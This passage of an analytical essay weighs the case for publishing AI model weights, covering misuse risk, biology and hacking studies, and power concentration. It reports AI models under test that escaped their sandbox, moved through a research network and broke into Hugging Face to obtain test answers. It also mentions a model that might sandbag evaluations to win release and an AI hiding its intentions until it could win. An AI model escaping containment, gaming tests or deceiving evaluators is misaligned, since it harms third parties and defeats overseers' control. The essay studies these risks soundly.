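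Greenblatt would probably oppose release once a model could either survive and copy itself on the internet without human help or significantly speed up AI research, which he put at perhaps 1.5 times the normal rate of progress in algorithms. He was less sure about models that could speed up research into new biological weapons, but thought releasing them would probably be harmful too. Even then, he doubted that campaigning against release would be worthwhile, because he guessed that large companies and governments would not want to publish such models anyway. That guess looks less safe now that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has promised, in July 2026, to publish the weights of Kimi K3. At the time, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap between open and closed models, or between Chinese and American ones, at perhaps three to five months.

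Greenblatt's main objection would not apply to the programming model, which does not help amateur biologists. But AI research consists largely of programming, so a model that greatly helps skilled programmers might also speed up AI research by half. Greenblatt would have to test for that before he could call the release acceptable.

### Objections to Greenblatt, and the wait for a warning

The most damaging comment under Greenblatt's essay questioned the research benefit. The commenter had looked for safety research that used DeepSeek's largest open models and found little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, the commenter said, which would become dangerous later and whose developers could more cheaply leave biology out of the training data. If that is right, most of the benefit could be had without releasing the largest models. Those who replied conceded that further open models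 might hardly matter, but noted that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to larger ones.

Others disputed the estimated deaths. One reader pointed out that terrorists could already do far more damage without biological weapons than they do now, and evidently don't try. Greenblatt agreed that this reduced the risk, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify probabilities as low as his. Another reader thought 0.1 per cent was too low. A third worried that a wave of attacks would make society worse at making decisions just when it needed to make good ones about AI, and that a country such as North Korea could adapt a model it couldn't build itself.

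One commenter raised an objection based on Greenblatt's own concern about takeover. A dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's tests, be approved for release and then spread out of control. The commenter also wanted some people to oppose release in advance, so that the public would trust them if things went wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar position for different reasons in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He is neutral about open weights and wants to save political effort for dangers that people must prevent before the first disaster. He counts AI takeover among these because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win, but he excludes hacking because a damaging wave of attacks would soon provoke governments to act. He expects much the same of biological attacks. Most bioterrorists are incompetent,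 and he thinks AI would make them twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably come first and serve as a warning. He would let the company publish the programming model and wait to see whether defenders could cope.

This is sensible about hacking, but I would be wrong to extend it to pathogens without more evidence.

Greenblatt's estimate of expected deaths comes largely from rare, enormous events, and a smaller one might not come first as a warning. Alexander admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the warning might never arrive. If a government banned open weights after an attack, it still could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

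### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to change the conditions that make releasing model weights dangerous. He set out his programme in November 2023 in *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He calls the programme d/acc, where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect better than they attack and that do not give more power to a central authority.

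In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that these two aims depend on each other. Free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people face either constant danger or a protector who takes permanent control. He therefore criticises decentralised AI enthusiasts who neglect defence, as well as people who would centralise control for safety, since the centre is often itself a source of danger.

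Buterin illustrates the programme with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of waste water and social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time, pocket air testers get an update to detect the new virus within a day of its identification, and filters already clean the air indoors. When 60 per cent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying at home, the disease dies out within two months. This is a partial answer to Amodei's point that a vaccination campaign takes years, because an air filter works against a virus that nobody has identified yet. But somebody must pay to install the filters beforehand, and until then the public would be largely undefended against a dangerous model.

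The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that powerful AI might arrive within a few years, long before the defences. In 2025 he offered two ways to gain time. The first was legal liability, mainly for people who use AI to cause harm, but also for companies that run or develop models. He suggested extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks during a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. He conceded that liability would do less about open models but thought the most powerful models would probably be closed, an assumption that Kimi K3 has since weakened.

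Buterin proposed creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval every week, and the approval would cover every such chip or none. This could restrain even a published model, because people would still have the files but large data centres could not run them. Consumer devices would be exempt, so small models could still run on them. Buterin called the measure a temporary solution, since a laptop can probably do in five years what needs a supercomputer today.

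Buterin gives no rule for releasing weights, but his programme favours publishing a coding model if defenders can make good use of it. Hospitals and banks could search their own software for flaws, and liability would push them to do so. The programme has less to offer against a model that helps amateur biologists, because the biological defences are further from ready. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), an April 2026 debate with the technology founder Guillaume Verdon, Buterin was still arguing over whether people can steer AI progress.

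### Tiered release

Tiered release would offer several levels of access to a model instead of a choice between publishing and withholding its weights. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose that a developer should have to demonstrate safety to qualify for each level.

Under one proposal, most models could stay open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers could apply for approval to download it, much as they now apply for medical records from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not expose the weights. If no arrangement made a model safe, the developer would not release it. Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons.

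The case for common standards is strong because developers currently set their own. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss in 2025 by deliberately training a version for malicious tasks. The company concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released gpt-oss. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's standard also changes as other models are released. If each new model only has to be about as safe as the last, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

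Özcan and colleagues do not say where to set the thresholds, and their evidence suggests that experts would struggle to agree. They compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that AI could not yet produce such a weapon without substantial human expertise, but they examined different kinds of system and conveyed very different degrees of urgency. Models restricted to approved users could also still leak, as LLaMA did.

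Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing is similar in its treatment of weaker models. In his statement for Anthropic, he welcomed industry plans to test the most capable models and entirely exempt weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

A tiered system would need to test the programming model separately for biology and hacking. The model would pass the biology test. If it also stayed below the hacking threshold, the company could publish the weights. Otherwise, only approved security researchers could have them. This restriction would keep the weights from many criminals, but also from defenders who needed them immediately, as Hugging Face's staff needed GLM-5.2 in July 2026.

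## How much danger does releasing weights add?

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what new things criminals could do with them. Both sides accepted this standard, called marginal risk, but in 2023 hardly anyone had measured it. Kapoor and colleagues set out a method for measuring it, tried it on two kinds of misuse, and then used it to grade the research on the dangers of open models.

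### Marginal risk in six steps

The method deals with one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
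6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The fourth step matters most, and its answer depends on what one compares the open model with. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but that adds little danger if Wikipedia has the same information. One can also compare an open model with a closed one, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

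One of their two cases is the automated search for software flaws. The attackers range from lone hackers to states. They have an advantage because they need only one flaw that works, while a defender has to worry about all of them. Even before language models, they had good tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange input until something breaks. Defenders run the same tools to find the flaws first, pay outsiders to report bugs, and build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.

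Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model to find flaws in software. When they showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a known flaw, both models spotted it. A company can monitor a closed model more easily, but it often cannot tell whether someone asking the model to find flaws wants to exploit them or fix them. AI could also help defenders, who can run it across their own systems, and Google had already added language models to its malware scanner. On this evidence, releasing weights added little risk.

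The low rating depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but not all of them held through 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in their other case, sexual images digitally altered or generated without the consent of the person shown. They cite several real incidents and call the added risk from open models considerable. The culprits are usually individuals or online groups, who target people they know as well as celebrities. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older AI methods to make more than 100,000 of them, all of women. Open image models made the problem worse because, once somebody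 has adapted one to depict a particular person, others need almost no skill to use it. A closed developer can refuse such requests, but users easily get round the guardrails on an open model.

Defence is also hard. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading. Websites can take down the images and the models adapted to make them, but abusers can move to anonymous or encrypted channels. Better safeguards on future models would not help much, because the old models will still be available.

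The best-documented harm from open weights in 2024 was therefore serious harm to individuals, far short of the mass casualties that the catastrophic-risk groups feared. It still supports their argument about irreversibility, because by the time the evidence satisfied the fourth step, nobody could withdraw the models.

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six incomplete. The exception dealt with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also graded Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks in the Centre for the Governance of AI's paper. That discussion identified no particular attackers, did not describe how common such attacks already were, and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any. An incomplete study may still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, but it cannot by itself show that open models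 have made society less safe.

This was a useful check on claims about the models of 2023. It was less fair to Seger and colleagues, who were mainly arguing about future models, which could not yet have contributed to an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete way to decide whether to release a model, because it covers only known risks and does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release. It also does not count what society loses when a developer keeps a model private. Nor does it get developers and websites to cooperate, even where it shows that they should.

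In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues also set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios". This omission matters most to the dispute because MIRI and Greenblatt worry mainly about losing control of AI, and a low rating for phishing or hacking tools does not address that worry. Anyone who treats the low ratings as a general verdict on open weights is claiming more than Kapoor and colleagues did.

### The biology experiments of 2023 and 2024

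The catastrophic-risk groups' usual example of misuse was a biological weapon. Between October 2023 and early 2024, three teams published experiments on how much a language model would help someone obtain one. The models are long out of date, but the gaps in each experiment still show what a convincing test would need.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe an event at MIT where 17 participants, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, pretended to be terrorists looking for the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They were told to make their bad intentions obvious. The researchers picked this virus because it killed at least 50 million people but would probably fail to spread today, since most people now have some immunity to its descendants.

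The participants put their questions to Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and to a version the researchers called "Spicy", which no longer had its safeguards. Meta's version almost always refused to help, while Spicy nearly always tried to, sometimes after a remark about ethics. After one to three hours, no participant had all the information needed to obtain the virus, but one had come very close. The researchers, who knew which answers to ignore, could get all of it from Spicy in under an hour. They estimated the computing cost of training Llama 2 at about $5 million and the cost of removing its safeguards at $200.

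The experiment showed convincingly that anyone with the weights could get around Meta's safeguards. But no group of participants tried the same task with only a search engine, so it did not show that the model's help made a difference. Kapoor and colleagues made this criticism, and a member of the experiment's team later accepted that such a group would have made the study more rigorous. The researcher still expected better models to be dangerous because they would act as cheap expert tutors. Other research had the same weakness. *Propaganda or Science*, an online critique, traced the biology citations in a policy paper against powerful open models and found that, apart from statements by Anthropic, they rested on a single "experiment" without a control group.

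Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) supplied the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked 12 teams of three people to plan a biological attack in one of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

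The teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and the teams without them averaged 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no team produced a satisfactory plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023.

Twelve teams are too few to show that chatbots made no difference. The published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The chatbots also still had their safeguards, which is a more serious problem for applying the result to open weights. One refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. An attacker with a downloaded model could have removed the refusals first.

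Results from three extra teams suggested that the people mattered more than the chatbot. Two teams that knew little about biology or language models produced the worst and third-worst of all 15 plans. A team skilled at tricking chatbots produced the best plan, which scored 5.24, although fewer experts assessed it and they were less strict. Its members succeeded at the biology mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully, with little help from the model.

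OpenAI ran the largest of the three experiments, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, a random half could use only the internet, and the others could also use GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks covering the stages of making a biological weapon. On a ten-point accuracy scale, participants with GPT-4 scored higher on average, by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

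Critics objected to that last statement. OpenAI had applied a correction that made the threshold for significance stricter, and Walsh (2024) reports that the results would have been significant without it. Walsh also disliked the scoring, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for getting later steps right, so someone who had found most of the answer could score about the same as someone who had found none of it. He thought both OpenAI and RAND had overstated their conclusions, since they had tested whether people could plan an attack or find information, which is far short of making a weapon.

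The experts in OpenAI's study used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Their half of the study came closest, among the three experiments, to a controlled test of a model without safeguards, but they already had doctorates in biology. Nobody had compared beginners using an unrestricted model with beginners using only a search engine, which would have tested the catastrophic-risk groups' claim much more directly.

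### Biology since 2025

By 2025 the models clearly knew more. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an overview from early 2026, describes a test that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, introduced in the spring of 2025. Its questions are about problems that come up in virology laboratories, and SecureBio designed them to require practical experience as well as textbook knowledge. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists. This weakened the common reassurance that models lacked the practical knowledge people gain from laboratory work.

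For *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) held long conversations with three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, their test case for other viruses. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

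The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily reverse RAND's earlier finding. Mouton and colleagues compared people who had a chatbot with people who did not. Brent and McKelvey judged the quality of the answers, which is not enough to show how well a beginner would do with them or how much of the same guidance the beginner could have found elsewhere.

According to Transformer, a trial by the non-profit Active Site had 153 novices attempt five tasks in a physical laboratory, some with a leading language model from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

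These findings do not necessarily conflict, because a model can answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be of little use to someone who cannot handle the lab equipment. When Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up the experts' research but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were more worried about a trained person with a grudge than about an amateur.

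Such people seem to be rare. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks in a database of more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median number of deaths was zero. This is good evidence that few people with the skill to carry out a biological attack have wanted to. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if many more people had the skill, and it does not rule out the rare, enormous attack that accounts for most of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate.

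Companies have also become less confident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. A company can put extra safeguards around a closed model like that, but Astral Codex Ten puts the best open models only about six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for biology, open models as capable as GPT-5.2 have probably existed since the middle of 2026, and anyone can remove their safeguards. The novices in Active Site's trial used an older model, so their failures are only modestly reassuring.

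Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a malicious version of it, assuming that people would remove the model's safeguards. This is a much better way to test an open model than questioning a version that still refuses. According to Özcan and colleagues, other people have since made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails, as OpenAI assumed they would. But OpenAI only compared gpt-oss with models already available, so we can't tell from the test whether those models were safe.

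How much danger a release adds also depends on other defences, which the fifth step of the marginal-risk method covers. In biology, the obvious defence is screening DNA orders. According to Transformer, American law did not require this in early 2026. President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which would have made federally funded researchers buy from companies that screen. Trump promised a wider rule in his own order, but the deadline passed without one, and two senators had only just introduced a bill. Requiring screening would reduce the danger from open models, closed models and people who use no AI.

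Most of the specialised AI tools that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations are already open source and have no guardrails. Transformer's experts thought creating a dangerous new organism would require such tools, while a chatbot mainly helps people follow known methods. The tools are still hard for a layperson to use, but as general models learn to operate them for users, releasing a capable general model could add more danger than its own knowledge of biology would suggest.

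Open weights probably add little biological risk when beginners use the models that researchers have tested in a laboratory. There is too little evidence to say the same for trained people or for the models of late 2026.

### Hacking after 2024

Hacking ability has advanced faster than the evidence on biology, and the low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to automated vulnerability detection now looks too low. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a Mythos model with exceptional hacking abilities. The break-in at Hugging Face happened three months later.

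Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An AI agent had got in through a malicious dataset, stolen passwords and other credentials, and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Its activity log contained more than 17,000 events. At that point the company did not know whether the attacker had tricked a closed model into helping or had used an open-weight model without restrictions.

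Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the intruders were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with their refusals reduced and without the usual filters, to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that the environment used to install packages, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine that was online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

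The attack did not involve open weights. OpenAI had not published the weights of either model, and it said that it had never meant to release the prototype at all. Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, in their defence when leading closed models blocked their analysis. In OpenAI's statement, Clem Delangue said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The incident showed that a serious accident can happen even when weights are kept private.

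Yet the incident should also worry people who favour release. The models attacked Hugging Face with their refusals reduced, and anybody who downloads an open model can reduce its refusals. Nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI thought they had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so this was a small case of the loss of control that Kapoor and colleagues had left out of their method. OpenAI could then deactivate the prototype, encrypt it and restrict access to it, but if the weights had been public, it could not have done the same to copies that others had downloaded.

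Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models lagged behind closed ones by four to seven months. If that lag still holds, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol should appear around the start of 2027. Astral Codex Ten reported in August 2026 that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

Two of the assumptions behind the low rating now look doubtful. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to keep better access to the best tools, but Hugging Face's defenders could not use the best closed models when they needed them, because a request to examine an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. Kapoor and colleagues had partly foreseen this problem. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, though other defenders still have to apply.

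They also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. In 2024 they could point out that a model had only spotted a flaw in a short piece of code. The models of 2026 found unknown flaws in working systems and linked several together, without seeing the source code. Defenders can use this ability too, and may gain more from it than attackers if they repair their software quickly. But many organisations are slow to make repairs, and criminals can succeed by attacking only those.

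Open weights therefore add more hacking risk than they did in 2024, but they also add more protection. Nobody can tell which effect is larger from one incident in which the attacking model was closed and the defending model was open. That would require records of how often criminals succeed with open models and how often defenders use them to stop an attack or fix a flaw in time.

### Whether a released model can stay safe

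A developer would not have to settle that balance if it could build a model that stayed safe in anyone's hands. So far, people have been able to remove a released model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Özcan and colleagues mention two lines of research that might change this: designing models that resist tampering, and "machine unlearning", or erasing chosen knowledge from a model after training. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail when somebody tries hard enough to defeat them. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them.

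The filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance* produced the most encouraging result. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some of them, they first ran the training data through a series of filters that removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to put the knowledge back, by fine-tuning the finished models on up to 300 million tokens of such text over as many as 10,000 training steps. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

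Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few dozen steps of this treatment. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models resisted it more than ten times better than the existing methods tested, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. This result greatly weakens the claim that a developer can do nothing to make open weights safer.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves found that a filtered model can still use dangerous material if someone supplies it, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine. Search access was already common in 2025, and models now routinely look things up as they work. Filtering therefore protects best against the misuse of information that is hard to find. It helps least when the information is already online and a user only needs a model to explain it patiently, which is the danger Gopal's team feared.

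Filtering might also work less well on larger models. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a much more capable model might use the ordinary biology left in its training data to work out some of what the filters removed. O'Brien and colleagues also measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, through questions on related biology. An attacker with more text and computing power could train a model for longer than they did.

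Filtering material on dangerous viruses out of training data also makes a model less useful to people who develop vaccines against them. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that he would leave out the microbiology of infectious diseases entirely and suspected that the loss was worth it. A developer could reduce the loss by publishing the filtered model's weights and giving approved scientists structured access to an unfiltered model through an interface.

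Filtering training data would work much less well for hacking than for virology. A developer can leave out virology and still have a good general model, but the knowledge that helps someone break into a computer is largely the knowledge that makes a good programmer. Filtering would also do little about loss of control. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face because they pursued a goal too single-mindedly, and deleting documents on a dangerous subject cannot remove that tendency.

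### What would change people's minds

The most useful experiment in biology would repeat Active Site's trial with the best open model available. The researchers would first remove the model's safeguards, then recruit trained biologists as well as beginners and give half of each group only a search engine. If many more people succeeded with the model than with only a search engine, openness advocates who accept the standard of marginal risk could no longer say the model adds nothing to what is online. Kapoor and colleagues say policymakers can consider further measures once someone has shown a significant added risk, but their example is stronger defences elsewhere, and they do not propose withholding weights. Some advocates would therefore respond to such a result by demanding DNA screening before any limits on weights, and they would have a good case if governments could introduce screening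 before the model spread.

If the model made no difference, the catastrophic-risk groups should accept its release as far as biology is concerned. They could accept it without changing their theory, and would still want the next model tested. They would have a stronger reason to worry less if a filtered model of the largest size remained unhelpful after long fine-tuning and with a search engine attached.

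For hacking, the evidence will probably come from real attacks. If investigators traced a wave of serious break-ins to open models, that would count heavily against release, especially if defenders with the same models could not keep up. If open models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol were available for a year or two and organisations repaired flaws faster than criminals used them, that would count just as heavily in favour.

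None of these results would give people who mainly fear loss of control much reason to change their minds. They would want a reliable way to tell whether a model will stay under control after strangers have altered it, and nobody has one. People who think takeover is a fantasy should consider what would count as evidence against their view. Models that break out of a closed test and attack another company without instructions are surely some evidence, even though these models did so only to cheat.

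Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and Transformer doubts that companies racing one another will run them carefully enough. By the time a trial ends, stronger models are usually on sale. Developers of open models have a particular reason to run a trial before release, when a bad result can still change their decision to release the weights.

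## Which policy concentrates power more?

LeCun most feared that a few companies would control AI, a danger that even perfect evidence about misuse would not address. The catastrophic-risk groups said they feared this too, but each side thought the other's policy would cause it.

### Two accounts of how power concentrates

LeCun thought safety rules would concentrate power. A large company can easily afford testing, legal advice and licences, but a small laboratory often cannot. The rules might also require developers to monitor their users, which a developer that publishes its weights cannot do. If enough open developers give up, everyone else has to rent models from the few companies that remain.

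LeCun told the Financial Times in October 2023 that companies were seeking "regulatory capture" under the guise of safety, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. He attributed the calls for regulation to a "superiority complex" among companies that trusted only themselves to develop AI safely. The Decoder lists "product regulation" among the things he wanted to guide AI, so his complaint was about rules on research and development, not all rules.

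In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues replied that open weights spread much less control than people suppose. They divided "democratising AI" into four questions: who helps develop AI, who can use it, who profits from it and who governs it. They thought open release helped most with development, since anyone could examine and modify a model. It helped least with governance, because a person who downloads a model has no say in what the developer builds next or whether it publishes the result.

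Seger and colleagues also thought that releasing models would do only a limited amount to spread AI development and profits. Few organisations could afford to train a leading model, so outsiders would mostly adapt models from large companies. Those companies could then build the best adaptations into their own products and hire people who already knew their tools. Seger and colleagues thought public oversight of developers would do more to spread control. They took LeCun's worry about regulatory capture seriously, and partly to prevent it, they wanted open-source communities and civil society to help design the rules.

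In a 2025 talk, Bengio said that open weights had "a positive political effect in terms of sharing of power", but that nobody could stop bad actors from using them.

Other critics distrusted large companies' openness but did not ask for weights to stay private. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that companies used "open" in confusing ways, often as marketing. They argued that a large company can use open AI to strengthen its position. If outside programmers build on its model, the company sets the standards they work to and gets their improvements for free. It can also present itself as a supporter of competition when governments consider regulating it. They wrote that even the most open models do not give people the resources to build AI from scratch.

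Some openness advocates held a similar view. In *AI and the Commons* (2024), Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness, agreed that openness alone was no "magic bullet" and called for investment in public digital infrastructure. Scott (2026) repeated the criticism when technology companies published a letter in defence of open weights, arguing that a release gives the public access to a corporate product but not ownership of it or any real power to govern it.

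The two sides were often talking about different kinds of power: the power to train a leading model, the power to use and adapt one, and the power to decide what developers build, who may have it and on what terms. A policy can spread one of these and concentrate another, so the evidence on each needs separate treatment.

### The power to train

In 2023, Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a new foundation model at $10 million to $100 million, and cited a projection that it would rise to between $1 billion and $10 billion. They expected nearly all frontier advances to come from a few well-funded laboratories. Spending since then supports that expectation. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital expenditure since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the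 four models with the highest scores on a widely used index in September 2026 were all closed.

The next four were open, however, and their developers are not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had done as well. By this measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

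The gap has not steadily closed. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind on its release in July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025. But the gap has stayed far below the two years MIRI estimated in March 2024.

Other measures show open models further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have prepared their models for the public questions, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. Barry found a lag of about six to seven months on hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that companies use internally.

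A lag of a few months hardly matters to a company that wants to answer customers' complaints. But it could matter a great deal if the leading laboratories use their best models to build better ones, because their lead could then grow quickly.

Catching up has also taken much less computation than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of its estimate for the original GPT-4 and about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and GPT-5, which was less than six months older, scored 150. The estimates exclude salaries and many other expenses, but they are evidence against the idea that only the very richest companies can train a nearly leading model.

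These cheaper models may depend on the expensive ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. The report adds that state investment funds and subsidised computing help the Chinese companies bear heavy losses. If this is right, the power to train models has spread to a few more companies partly because they could copy the leaders, and some of them have government support. Published weights do little to spread this power directly.

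### The power to use and adapt

Open weights have done much more for people who want to use AI. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers can diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Mozilla chose these examples to promote openness, but they are good ones because a large company would have little reason to provide either service.

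In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were used in finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. The developers named computing costs, security and maintenance as their main difficulties. Anyone may download the weights of a very large open model, but running it reliably takes money and skilled staff.

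Specialised companies now sell this service. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's developer interface handled at the end of March. The paper also describes a fear that cheap open models will make AI models interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic. This supports LeCun's account, because a company cannot charge whatever it likes when customers have a cheaper model that is nearly as good. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three index points behind the best closed model, at 60 per cent of the price.

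Most of the competition comes from China. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market and misses, for example, people who use ChatGPT directly. But *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, found a similar pattern among adapted models. Developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, more than of any other family. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which then attract more users. Widder and colleagues had described American companies gaining from outside developers in much the same way.

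In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the two House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese models. Their evidence came partly from Airbnb and DoorDash. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers to help with about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought it might take six months to replace one embedded in a larger system. Neither company had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

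Airbnb's experience so far favors open weights, because Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copies of its models or raise their price. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. A company that rents a closed model, from any country, has none of this independence.

The chairmen were more worried about later models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Airbnb could keep using the copies it has but would need another source for newer models. The developer also chose what the model learned, and the chairmen warn that the model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. They also warn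 that another company can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin.

The chairmen compared the models to the Huawei network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion replacing. The comparison is only partly fair, because a downloaded model does not need spare parts from its maker, and Airbnb could replace one without replacing any hardware. But they are right that copies of a model are harder to trace than equipment.

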